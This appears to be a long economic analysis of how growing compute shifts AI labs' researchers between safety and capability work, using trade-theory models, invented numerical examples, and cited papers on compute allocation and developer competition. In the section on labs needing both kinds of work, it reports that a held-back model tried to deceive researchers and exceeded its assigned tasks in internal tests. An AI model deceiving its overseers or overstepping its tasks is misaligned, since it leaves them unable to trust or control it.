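Anthropic's supervision project exists in two versions, one in which people did nearly all the work and one in which chips did most of it. A lab would choose between them by price, so the compute intensity of safety research isn't fixed. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, both safety and capability research will use more of it per person. If safety research responds more strongly, it can overtake capability research in compute per person, which economists call a factor intensity reversal.

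The strength of the response is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. The invented lab starts with a researcher costing as much as 10 units of compute. Suppose that σ is 0.5 for capability research, because a big experiment needs its chips whatever they cost, and 1.5 for safety research, because models can take over much of the reading and grading. (Both values are invented.) Then:

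Capability: units per researcher = 20 × (fall in the relative cost of compute)^0.5

Safety: units per researcher = 4 × (fall in the relative cost of compute)^1.5

| Compute is cheaper, relative to researchers, by a factor of | Units per capability researcher | Units per safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 63 | 126 |
| 25 | 100 | 500 |

If the two elasticities differ by 1, the ranking reverses once compute is five times cheaper. This would take about six years if computing power per dollar improves at its historical rate and pay stays steady. If the elasticities differ by 0.5, compute would have to become 25 times cheaper, which would take twice as long. If they are equal, both fields increase their compute use by the same proportion and the ranking never changes. Chip rents rose in 2026, which delays any reversal.

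More compute alone can't cause the reversal while the lab does both kinds of research and their relative price stays constant. But once the lab has more than 20 units of compute per researcher, it has no safety researchers left, and additional chips make compute cheaper relative to researchers. With these elasticities and the same relative price of safety work, safety research becomes worthwhile again when the lab has 100 units per researcher. By then, compute is 25 times cheaper, safety projects use 500 units per researcher, and additional chips move people from capability research to safety research.

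The lab thus gives up safety research when its compute reaches 20,000 units and starts it again at 100,000. It restarts because the field that can more easily replace people with chips gains most when chips are very cheap, and its costs eventually fall back to what its output is worth. With other elasticities, the second threshold would lie elsewhere or might not exist. Because of this reversal, two organisations with the same technology can respond to extra compute in opposite ways. A university group with 10 units per researcher would lose safety researchers when it got more chips, while a company with 200 units per researcher would gain them.

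It is unclear whether safety work is easier to automate than capability research. The 12 percent figure, if it is safety's share of AI-driven research, is a small sign that it is. But Anthropic also reports that Claude does best on experiments where someone else has set the goal and the measure of success. One recurring test is to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible, and the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Capability research has many such measures. Whether a model has misled someone is harder to score, and if that makes safety work harder to automate, cheaper compute would widen the gap between the two fields.

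### What the estimates of substitution show

Economists have tried to measure σ for AI research as a whole. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether AI systems could rapidly speed up AI research without more chips, which is far easier if thinking can replace experiments. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. To estimate σ, they looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

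The two estimates of σ are very different. In the baseline specification, σ is 2.58, so compute and researchers substitute for each other easily. If researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, a lab would use about six times as much compute per researcher. In the other specification, σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that research needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions.

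The baseline specification uses raw compute as an input. The alternative uses the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, which is research compute divided by the compute for training those models, times a constant. Over the decade, the price of raw compute fell sharply relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages. Throughout, labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This is what one would expect if researchers and raw compute are substitutes, or if researchers can't easily replace near-frontier experiments.

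Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two specifications. Better data supports the baseline, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which no lab reported year by year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is very different. The regression absorbs any constant error in the ratio, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would bias both estimates. The near-frontier estimate is especially vulnerable to this bias because the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, so the R² of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. The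 headcounts also include operations and product staff, and some of the wage data comes from job postings and salary websites.

Later models address the question but do not settle it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck in AI research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model the case of strong complements. Both cite Whitfill and Wu on this point, so neither adds an independent estimate.

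None of this measures safety and capability research separately, so it can't show whether a reversal is coming. σ also doesn't affect the size of the Rybczynski effect while relative prices are constant. But if useful experiments have to keep up with the largest models, as in the near-frontier specification, the compute each project needs rises with the lab's compute, which the fixed recipes don't account for.

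Suppose the invented lab's compute quadruples to 67,200 units with no hiring. If each project needed as much compute as before, no safety research would remain and most of the new chips would be idle. Now suppose the models have grown too, and a capability project needs 80 units instead of 20, while a safety project still needs 4. The lab then uses all its people and chips with 832 capability researchers and 168 safety researchers, so safety research loses 32 of its 200 people. If safety projects also need four times as much compute, because they have to study the new models, the split stays at 800 and 200.

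By Jones's rule, an increase in the compute a project needs has the same effect as a decrease in the compute a lab has. Much of the fourfold annual growth in compute may therefore go into making each experiment bigger, and only the remainder would draw researchers from safety to capabilities work. The simple model predicts that labs would lose their safety teams within six weeks, and this is probably a large part of why they haven't. If safety researchers can learn what they need from small models while capability teams can't, the gap in compute use between the fields widens and some researchers still move.

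### Where capability research begins

So far, this report has assumed that every project belongs to one field or the other. In practice, someone has to decide which field a project belongs to, and the most careful attempts come from people who want to verify an AI slowdown. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out how this could work in practice.

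Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as "compute that has any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. They class the remaining research, which has minimal effects on capabilities, as non-capabilities R&D. They concede that capabilities compute is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. The exact line doesn't matter much for their purpose, provided a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has classified as something else.

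That rule suits a slowdown, where the danger is that capabilities work will be presented as safety work, but it suits the theorem less well. Under this definition, a method that makes a model more honest and also slightly more useful is capabilities work, even if nobody cared much about the usefulness. Anthropic's 6 percent is based on a similar rule, so both figures are lower limits on the compute used to make models safer.

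Classifying the same projects differently can change the sign of the predicted effect, even if the lab's staff and work stay the same. Suppose a lab has 10 percent of its researchers and 6 percent of its research compute on projects that serve only safety. Another 3 percent of researchers and 8 percent of compute are on projects that serve both safety and capabilities, perhaps because these involve training large models. If the lab counts the shared projects as capability work, safety uses less compute per researcher than capability work does, and the effect is −22.5. If it counts them as safety work, safety has 13 percent of the researchers and 14 percent of the compute, and the theorem predicts that extra compute would expand it.

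Dean and Larsen's scheme could still supply much of the missing data. Companies would publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, which is better than data from a single week in July. They would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, sampled at random in proportion to compute, so that readers could judge whether the labels were right. The underlying log would record an owner for each research workload. By counting the owners in each category, an auditor could estimate safety's share of researchers using the same definitions as for its share of compute. The count would miss theorists who never submit a job, and the auditor would need a rule for people who own jobs in more than one category.

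Accuracy would still be a problem. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a company were trying hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to show that a company has halved its capability research. But if the error is 6 percent of all the compute under audit, it is at least as large as all the compute Anthropic reported for safety, and the audit would be useless for comparing λL with λK.

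### Projects that serve both aims

Better labels can't solve the problem entirely, because some work produces two things at once. Economists call this joint output, and a standard example is raising sheep for both wool and meat. Similarly, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully contributes to both safety and capability. The theorem assumes that each field makes one product from its own inputs. With joint output, the two equations for researchers and compute still hold, but they determine how many projects of each type a lab runs, and the amount of safety those projects produce has to be calculated separately.

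In the simplest version, capability projects produce some safety as a by-product, and each contributes a quarter as much as a dedicated safety project. The invented lab starts with 800 capability projects and 200 safety projects, which produce 400 units of safety. After a 10 percent increase in compute, it has 905 and 95, which produce about 321. Safety output falls by about 20 percent, compared with 52.5 percent when there is no by-product. Each researcher who switches to capabilities lowers safety output by three quarters of a unit, and the loss would disappear only if capability researchers contributed as much to safety as safety researchers do. If each capability project instead creates risks that undo a tenth of a safety project, the same increase in compute cuts net safety output from 120 to 4.5.

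Now suppose the lab can also run a joint project, which takes one researcher and 12 units of compute and advances capability and safety each by half as much as a dedicated project would. At the lab's wage and rent, it costs 22 and is worth 22, of which 15 comes from capability and 7 from safety. If it were even slightly more profitable, the lab would run 600 capability projects, 400 joint projects and no dedicated safety projects. Safety output would stay at about 200 units, but under Anthropic's counting rule, safety's share of both researchers and compute would fall to zero.

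With 10 percent more compute, this lab would run 810 capability projects and 190 joint ones. Its safety output would fall from about 200 to about 95, the same drop as in the original example, but its published safety share would be zero both before and after. A lab's reported safety share can therefore collapse without any drop in its safety output, or stay constant while that output falls by about half.

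The outcome depends on which projects use the most compute per researcher, whatever their purpose. Suppose the joint projects are full-scale safety training and use 24 units per researcher, while the lab's other projects are small capability experiments that use 12. With 1,000 researchers and 16,800 units, the lab runs 400 joint projects and 600 experiments. With 10 percent more compute, it runs 540 joint projects. If each joint project still counts as half a safety project, safety output rises from 200 to 270, even though every project in the lab counts as capability research under Dean and Larsen's definition.

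## When the relative value of safety work can change

When the invented lab's compute grows by 10 percent, 105 of its 200 safety researchers move to capability research. This prediction assumes that the lab values the next safety project as much as before, although it now runs fewer than half as many. A real lab might value safety projects more as they became scarcer. Fewer researchers would then leave, and in some cases researchers would move into safety instead.

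### Who could play the world market

Trade economists hold prices constant because they often have a small country in mind. Suppose such a country makes clothing and steel, acquires a lot of machinery, and stops making clothing. Its people can still buy as much clothing as before from abroad, using the money from steel. The country made a tiny part of the world's clothing, so the world price hardly changes.

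A university group is in a similar position. It produces safety research for journals, grant-makers and employers, and how much they value a good result doesn't depend on how many the group produces. If the group got more chips and switched to capability research, the supply of safety research elsewhere would barely change.

A large lab fits the picture less well. It can read other organisations' published interpretability work for free, which is a bit like importing clothing. But it can't easily import tests of its own unreleased model, or a fix for a fault that only its model has. For that kind of work, the lab is closer to a country that doesn't trade, and the value of the next project depends on how much the lab has already done.

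The field as a whole has no outside market. If all labs and universities do less safety research, nobody else makes up the difference. Compute has also grown nearly everywhere at once. A small country can treat world prices as fixed only if the rest of the world isn't acquiring machinery at the same time. Similarly, even a university group too small to affect the value of safety research would see that value change.

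### How the price limits the shift

Jones added buyers to the two-industry model. The demand elasticity, σD, measures how readily labs and funders switch between safety and capability research when the relative price changes. If σD is 2, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of safety research reduces the amount of it they want, relative to capability research, by 2 percent. The supply elasticity, σS, is the percentage by which safety output rises relative to capability output when the relative price of safety research rises by 1 percent.

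With both elasticities, the gap between the growth of the two outputs is:

gC − gS = [1/(λL − λK)] × [σD/(σD + σS)] × (gK − gL)

The first and last terms give the shift at constant prices. The middle term is between 0 and 1 and scales the shift down. Rybczynski's result is the extreme case in which the middle term approaches 1. This happens when σD is very large, because buyers then accept almost any mix of the two kinds of research at the old price.

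To work out numbers for the invented lab, we change one assumption in the example and make a researcher cost as much as 4 units of compute instead of 10. A capability project is then worth 24 units of compute and a safety project 8. Compute makes up five sixths of the cost of a capability project and half the cost of a safety project. The lab still has 16,800 units of compute and 1,000 researchers, with 800 working on capabilities and 200 on safety.

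We also have to specify how teams substitute compute for researchers. The simplest choice is a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which each input's share of costs is constant. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, every team uses twice as much compute per researcher, so it spends the same fraction of its budget on each as before. In the previous section's notation, σ is 1 for both kinds of research.

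At constant prices, 1 percent more compute makes capability output grow by 6.56 percent relative to safety output. Buyers don't want that much more capability research at the old price, so the relative price of safety work rises. If σD is 1 and σS is about 18.7, its value for this lab, a price rise of only a third of 1 percent reverses 6.23 of the 6.56 percent. Buyers accept the remaining 0.33 percent because safety work has become relatively more expensive. The shift is then about a twentieth of its size at constant prices.

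The supply of safety research responds so strongly partly because the field is small, so a few new researchers change its output a lot. It also responds strongly because a small change in the relative value of projects causes a larger change in what researchers earn relative to compute, three times as large in this lab, which leads teams to change their mix of researchers and compute.

When the relative value of safety work can change, extra compute has the least effect on the balance between safety and capability output if both fields use similar amounts of compute per researcher. With a constant relative value, the effect in such cases was enormous. When a safety researcher used 19 units of compute and a capability researcher 20, 1 percent more compute cut safety output by 99 percent. With σD at 1 and Cobb-Douglas production, the same increase makes capability output grow less than 0.01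 percentage points faster than safety output.

### Doubling the lab's compute

The formula applies to small changes, so doubling compute to 33,600 units requires calculating the whole outcome. Four cases show how this works.

If prices stay constant, the lab stops doing safety research once it has 20,000 units of computing power. It is well past that point, so all 1,000 researchers do capability research, with 33.6 units each. The lab would start safety research again only if the relative price of safety research rose by about 19 percent.

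**When σD is 1**, buyers spend a constant fraction of their money on safety research. At the start, they spend 1,600 on safety and 19,200 on capability. Researchers receive half of the safety money (800) and a sixth of the capability money (3,200), so safety has a fifth of the payroll and a fifth of the researchers. These shares don't depend on the amount of compute, so safety research keeps exactly 200 people however many chips arrive.

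When σD is 2, more compute still raises the relative price of safety work by about 25 percent, because safety work depends more on researchers, who are now the scarce input. Buyers respond by cutting the ratio of safety to capability research by 36 percent. This cut is larger than the price rise, so safety's share of spending falls, and safety work keeps about 167 researchers.

**When σD is 0.5**, the relative price of safety work rises by about 27 percent, but buyers reduce the ratio of safety to capability work by only 11 percent. They therefore spend a larger share of their money on safety, and about 20 researchers move from capability research to safety, bringing the number of safety researchers to about 220.

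| σD | Safety researchers | Change in safety output | Change in capability output | Change in the relative price of safety work | Cost of a researcher, in units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 0 | −100% | +93% | 0% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 101 | −32% | +86% | +22% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 167 | +16% | +81% | +25% | 7.8 |
| 1 | 200 | +41% | +78% | +26% | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 220 | +57% | +77% | +27% | 8.2 |
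| 0 | 242 | +75% | +75% | +28% | 8.3 |

When σD is 2, safety research loses a sixth of its people but produces 16 percent more, because each remaining researcher has nearly twice as much compute. In the fixed-price model, safety output could not rise while researchers left, because compute per researcher stayed constant. Total safety output falls only if σD is above about 2.8.

In the last row, the opposite extreme from Rybczynski's, buyers insist that safety and capability output grow in step, whatever the cost, and safety research gains only 42 people. Using the earlier figure of 10 units per researcher instead of 4 would give 163, 200 and 223 safety researchers in the three middle cases (σD of 2, 1 and 0.5), so the choice matters little.

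### How easily chips replace people

The threshold of 1 comes from assuming Cobb-Douglas production. If σ is the same in both kinds of research, safety's share of researchers falls when σD is larger than σ and rises when σD is smaller.

Extra compute makes researchers more expensive relative to chips. This raises the cost of safety projects relative to capability projects, because researchers' pay is a larger share of their cost, so buyers shift towards capability work. The size of that shift depends on σD. But teams also replace researchers with chips, and capability teams, which already rely more on compute, reduce the number of researchers per project by more. That frees researchers for safety work, and the number freed depends on σ.

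Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for AI research, 2.58 and roughly zero, therefore matter here, although they didn't affect the result at constant prices. The table shows the number of safety researchers after compute doubles.

| | σ of 0.5 | σ of 1 | σ of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σD of 0.5 | 200 | 220 | 230 |
| σD of 1 | 165 | 200 | 222 |
| σD of 2 | 114 | 167 | 208 |

If the estimate of 2.58 for σ is right, safety research gains people even when buyers are fairly willing to swap it for capability research. If chips can hardly replace researchers, safety research loses people unless buyers are almost completely unwilling to swap. We therefore need evidence about σ, as well as about demand, to tell whether safety research gains or loses people.

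### The same reversal in economic growth

*Capital Deepening and Nonbalanced Economic Growth* (Acemoglu and Guerrieri, 2008) presents the general model behind this reversal. The model economy has two sectors with Cobb-Douglas production, one more capital-intensive than the other, and a final product that combines their outputs. Capital per worker grows over time. The elasticity of substitution between the two outputs corresponds to σD.

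In the lab's notation, with D for the difference between the two fields in compute's share of costs, their formula for the growth in safety's share of compute, per 1 percent of extra compute, is:

(1 − σD) × D × (1 − λK) / [1 − (1 − σD) × D × (λL − λK)]

D is a third for the lab. If σD is 0.5, safety's share of compute rises by about 0.16 percent for each 1 percent of extra compute, and doubling compute raises the share from 4.8 to 5.3 percent. If σD is above 1, safety's share falls as compute grows. If σD is exactly 1, the two outputs can grow at different rates, but neither capital nor labour moves between sectors. Safety's share of researchers always moves in the same direction as its share of compute.

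With an elasticity below 1, the capital-intensive sector's output grows faster even as workers and capital keep leaving it, because its product becomes so much cheaper that its share of spending falls. Acemoglu and Guerrieri found the same pattern in American data from 1948 to 2005. Output grew faster in capital-intensive industries, but employment and the value of output grew faster in the others. With plausible numbers, their model explained between a sixth and a third of the relative rise in employment in the less capital-intensive industries. Most of the rise therefore had other causes, such as changes in what people want to buy as they get richer.

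In the model, better research methods in one sector also push workers and capital out of that sector when the elasticity is below 1. A discovery that made capability research much more productive would therefore move researchers into safety, while one that made safety research more productive would move some of them back to capability work, even though total safety output would rise.

Acemoglu and Guerrieri had evidence that their elasticity was below 1 for the American economy, but none of that evidence applies to AI labs. Compute at a leading lab has also grown by more in one year than a country's capital stock does in decades, and the lab may take longer to adjust its priorities than to receive new chips.

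### Signs that labs need both

If capability research is worth little without safety research, economists call the two complements, and σD is low. The clearest recent sign that they are complements came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI held back a finished model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but that in internal tests it had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

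OpenAI had paid for the extra capability but couldn't sell it. More capability research would then have added little to the company's revenue, while fixing the model's behaviour could have let it earn money from the whole project. A lab that saw capability and safety work as close substitutes would have shipped the model and accepted the risk.

The same pressure already applied to training. Beaumont reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models the week before and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company held back Astra, argues that labs should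 have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If labs followed that rule, they would need some safety work for each large training run as well as for each release.

Laws also link compute to demand for safety testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit that law's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Unlike the company's older internal rules, the framework depends on legal compute thresholds. As compute grows, more models pass such thresholds, so the demand for testing grows too.

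These examples fit a σD well below 1 for safety work that a lab needs in order to train or release its next model. They are weaker evidence about the number of safety researchers, because a legal duty applies to each model, and a lab that trains one model with four times the compute may run much the same tests as before. A bar also differs from a smooth demand curve, since the next safety project may be worth a whole product launch to a lab that hasn't met the bar, but the lab may see little reason to pay for more once it has.

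Some of the new safety effort also needs chips more than people. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports on expanded monitoring that adds about a fifth to the compute cost of the work it covers. This monitoring is an operating cost and mostly isn't safety research, but it could still affect where researchers work. If every capability project in the invented lab needed 24 units of compute instead of 20, and recipes were otherwise fixed, the original 16,800 units would support only 640 capability researchers, and the other 360 would work on safety. A 19 percent increase in compute would then restore the old split of 800 and 200, so at OpenAI's growth rate the effect would last a little over six weeks.

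### Signs of weak demand

OpenAI doesn't hold back every risky model. Weeks earlier, it had started to release GPT-6 Astra with added security restrictions, even though this was the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI will trade some safety for capability, within limits.

After early evidence of Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI moved the model to more secure systems on August 7. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, and the number allocated to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. So a safety restriction on one model freed compute for work on others. The figures sort GPUs by class of model, so some of the increase may have gone to safety research.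 But a lab with several models in development has other uses for its chips when work on one model stalls, which makes σD higher for the lab than for any single model.

Competition further weakens demand for safety work. A lab that raises its own safety standards is delayed, and rivals may take its customers. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other labs, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with competitors may be difficult. OpenAI also promises in a policy statement to push for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A company would have less need of such agreements if it could set its own standards without losing business. Formal models of rival developers examine this problem.

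However, low demand for safety work is not the same as elastic demand. A lab that cares little about safety will have a small safety team, but that team won't necessarily shrink when compute grows. It will shrink if the value the lab places on safety work barely rises as that work becomes scarcer. Competition probably also limits that rise, since customers may not reward a lab for a higher safety standard, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't measure this effect.

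Outside the labs, fixed budgets are the bigger problem. Suppose a charity funds all the safety work in the invented example with a grant of 1,600, which stays the same when compute doubles. Capability projects keep their value of 24. Researchers' pay rises from 4 to about 6.7, because capability teams with more chips can afford to pay more. The half of the grant that goes to pay now covers about 119 researchers instead of 200. Each has more compute than before, but safety output still falls by about 19 percent.

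This result is worse than the one with σD at 1, even though spending doesn't depend on the price in either case, because the charity's budget doesn't grow with the field. Jones assumed that the ratio in which people want the two goods depends only on their relative price, so a richer economy buys more of both in the same proportions. When charities have fixed endowments, demand for safety work grows less than that assumption implies.

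Safety work may become relatively more valuable as society gets richer. Gan discusses two growth models, by the economists Charles Jones (not the trade theorist Ronald Jones) and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which society divides its research effort between consumption and safety. If people gain less and less from further consumption, a richer society in both models shifts resources towards safety, because staying alive to enjoy the wealth becomes worth more. In Gan's own model, by contrast, safety spending is higher early on, relative to what customers get, partly because the danger ends when AI reaches its most capable level and knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer.

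A rule could also fix how a lab's safety spending responds to extra compute. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A lab that kept safety at a constant fraction of its research spending would behave as if σD were 1. In the Cobb-Douglas example, extra compute would then leave the number of safety researchers unchanged. In 2023, OpenAI instead pledged a fixed amount of compute, a fifth of what it had secured by then, to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. That amount became a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the total grew.

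A σD below 1 seems plausible for tests and fixes that a leading lab must complete before its next release. Long-term research that no release depends on, and safety work that charities fund, probably become less able to attract researchers as compute grows. Economists who study immigration have also found it hard to tell how far prices adjust.

### What researchers' pay can reveal

The constant-price model predicts that extra compute leaves researchers' pay unchanged relative to chip rents. Checking this prediction doesn't require classifying research as safety or capability work. If the relative price of safety work rises instead, researchers' pay rises relative to chip rents. In the example with Cobb-Douglas production and σD at 1, doubling compute also doubles a researcher's pay, from 4 units of compute to 8.

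Chip rents fell for part of the period from 2023 to 2026. In June 2025, Amazon announced a 44 percent cut to the on-demand price of its H100 servers. For relative pay to have stayed constant, AI researchers' pay would also have had to fall by 44 percent, but it was rising, at least at the top. That same month, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Relative pay also rose in Whitfill and Wu's data for the decade to 2024.

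Chip rents started rising in 2026, and Epoch AI found that the price of a chip-hour was up about 30 percent by May. Researchers' pay would have had to rise by the same proportion within a few months to keep up. Public pay data are too patchy to show whether it did. Much of their pay is in company shares, whose value changes with every funding round, and offers to a few famous researchers don't show what the average researcher earns.

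Chip rents fell up to 2025, which is evidence against constant prices, but customers also affect what chips cost. Anthropic said in a filing quoted by Gan that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 to save capacity for existing ones. When customers compete with researchers for the same chips, rents can rise even if research compute is growing quickly.

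New technology could also distort the test's result, but in a predictable direction. In Jones's equations, a productivity gain in one industry affects wages and rents like a subsidy to that industry, and it favours the input that the industry uses most. In the invented lab at constant prices, making capability projects 1 percent more productive would cut researchers' pay relative to rents by about 3 percent. Faster progress in capability research therefore can't explain the rise in researchers' relative pay before 2026, though it might explain part of the later rise in rents.

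Even perfect pay data would be little help in estimating σD. In the first table, a researcher's pay would buy 7.8 units of compute when σD is 2 and 8.2 when it is 0.5, a difference far too small to detect in salary surveys. Relative pay depends much more on σ. With σD at 1, doubling compute raises relative pay by about a third if σ is 2.58 and almost quadruples it if σ is 0.5. A better estimate of σD would have to come from the labs' choices, such as how many people they moved to safety work after holding back a model.

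## Developers who choose between safety and performance

A demand elasticity describes how readily a lab trades safety for capability, but it doesn't explain the lab's preferences. Several formal models start from those preferences, assuming that a developer wants to beat its rivals and avoid a disaster, and divides its resources accordingly. None of these models treats researchers as a separate input, so they can't show whether compute draws people out of safety research. They do show how a developer's preferred use of compute changes as it gets more.

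### When compute gets cheaper

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete to build a dangerous technology. Each developer buys compute at a given price and uses an amount Xp for performance and an amount Xs for safety:

Performance: p = B × Xp^β

Safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. With 1 percent more compute, performance rises by β percent, and safety rises by α percent if performance stays the same. If performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute doesn't change, safety falls by θ percent, so a high θ means that stronger systems are much harder to make safe. θ can also be negative, and Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe.

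A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so an s of 19 means a 95 percent chance of not causing one. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of every developer's chance of not causing one. The winner receives a prize of 1 only if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer loses d.

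With identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and a developer quadruples the compute it uses for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute doubles its safety, but the stronger performance divides safety by 2^θ. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel. If θ is larger, safety has lower returns to scale than performance, and increasing both uses of compute by the same factor makes the developer more dangerous.

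Developers don't have to grow in proportion, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium, where each developer's choice is the best reply to the others', for many parameter values. They checked the rule numerically but did not prove it. The table shows a case with two developers, α = β = 0.5, and a loss from disaster equal to the value of the prize. Each developer starts with a 95 percent chance of not causing a disaster, and then the price of compute falls by three quarters.

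| θ | Chance of no disaster, before | After | Safety's share of compute, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.3% | 92.2% | 26% | 21% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 90.3% | 88.7% | 35% | 42% |

In every row, the developers buy about four times as much compute. The share they put into safety moves in the opposite direction from how safe they are. When θ is 0.5, a disaster becomes less likely, so there is less to prevent and developers shift towards performance. When θ is 1.5, they put a larger share into safety but still end up less safe. So a lab's falling safety share isn't necessarily a bad sign, and a rising one may only mean that the problem is getting harder.

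In this model, as in the Rybczynski theorem, the effect of more compute depends on a technical difference between safety and performance work. The difference is in compute per researcher in the theorem and in returns to scale in this model. But a developer in the model can buy as much compute as it is willing to pay for, and there is no workforce to divide, so safety work can grow without performance work shrinking. Jensen and colleagues say they leave out researchers partly because developers can add chips more easily than people when prices change. Rybczynski's mechanism also matters most when chips are easier to add than people.

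There is little evidence on θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as language models grew, which suggests a low value. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra, which became more persistent but also went beyond its assigned tasks, suggests a higher value, though neither example comes close to measuring θ.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a government that subsidises compute for one developer. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, the developer would have a reason to keep improving it even without rivals.

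Smaller subsidies can reduce safety. When θ is low, helping the stronger of two developers leads the weaker one to cut corners on safety, so helping the weaker one can be safer. When θ is higher, helping the stronger developer is better because a bigger lead puts it under less pressure. At the highest values of θ in the example, offering no subsidy is safest.

Subsidizing the more cautious developer isn't always right either. It is right if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two developers differ only a little, the subsidy may lead the rival to take more risks. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing compute prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

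### Taking compute from customers or from research

In Gan's model, a regulator decides how a single lab divides its compute, and rivals' prices and performance are not directly included. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. That period lasts 18 months if the lab spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. Each month that a capable AI model exists adds some risk of catastrophe, and so does each gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk.

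Gan assumes that half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute, while the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

Learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Tripling safety's share of compute from 5 to 15 percent speeds up learning about safety by only 37 percent. The formula uses the share of compute and not the amount, so a lab that gets more chips and keeps its shares the same speeds up its capability research but learns no faster about safety.

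More compute can therefore harm safety even if no researchers move. Suppose the lab had twice as much compute from the start and the same shares. By Gan's baseline formulas, it would finish in about 14.4 months with a fifth less safety knowledge, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 82 percent. The assumption about shares is strong, and Gan also tests versions in which safety learning does grow with compute.

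The regulator can take additional compute for safety from customers or from capability research. Gan limits customers' total loss to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the delay at any stage to 12 months. If the compute is taken from customers at a constant rate, safety's share of compute can rise to 14.8 percent, which reduces customers' share to 35.2 percent.

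Taking the next unit of compute from capability research reduces cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each advance. But slower research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would have released when it finished.

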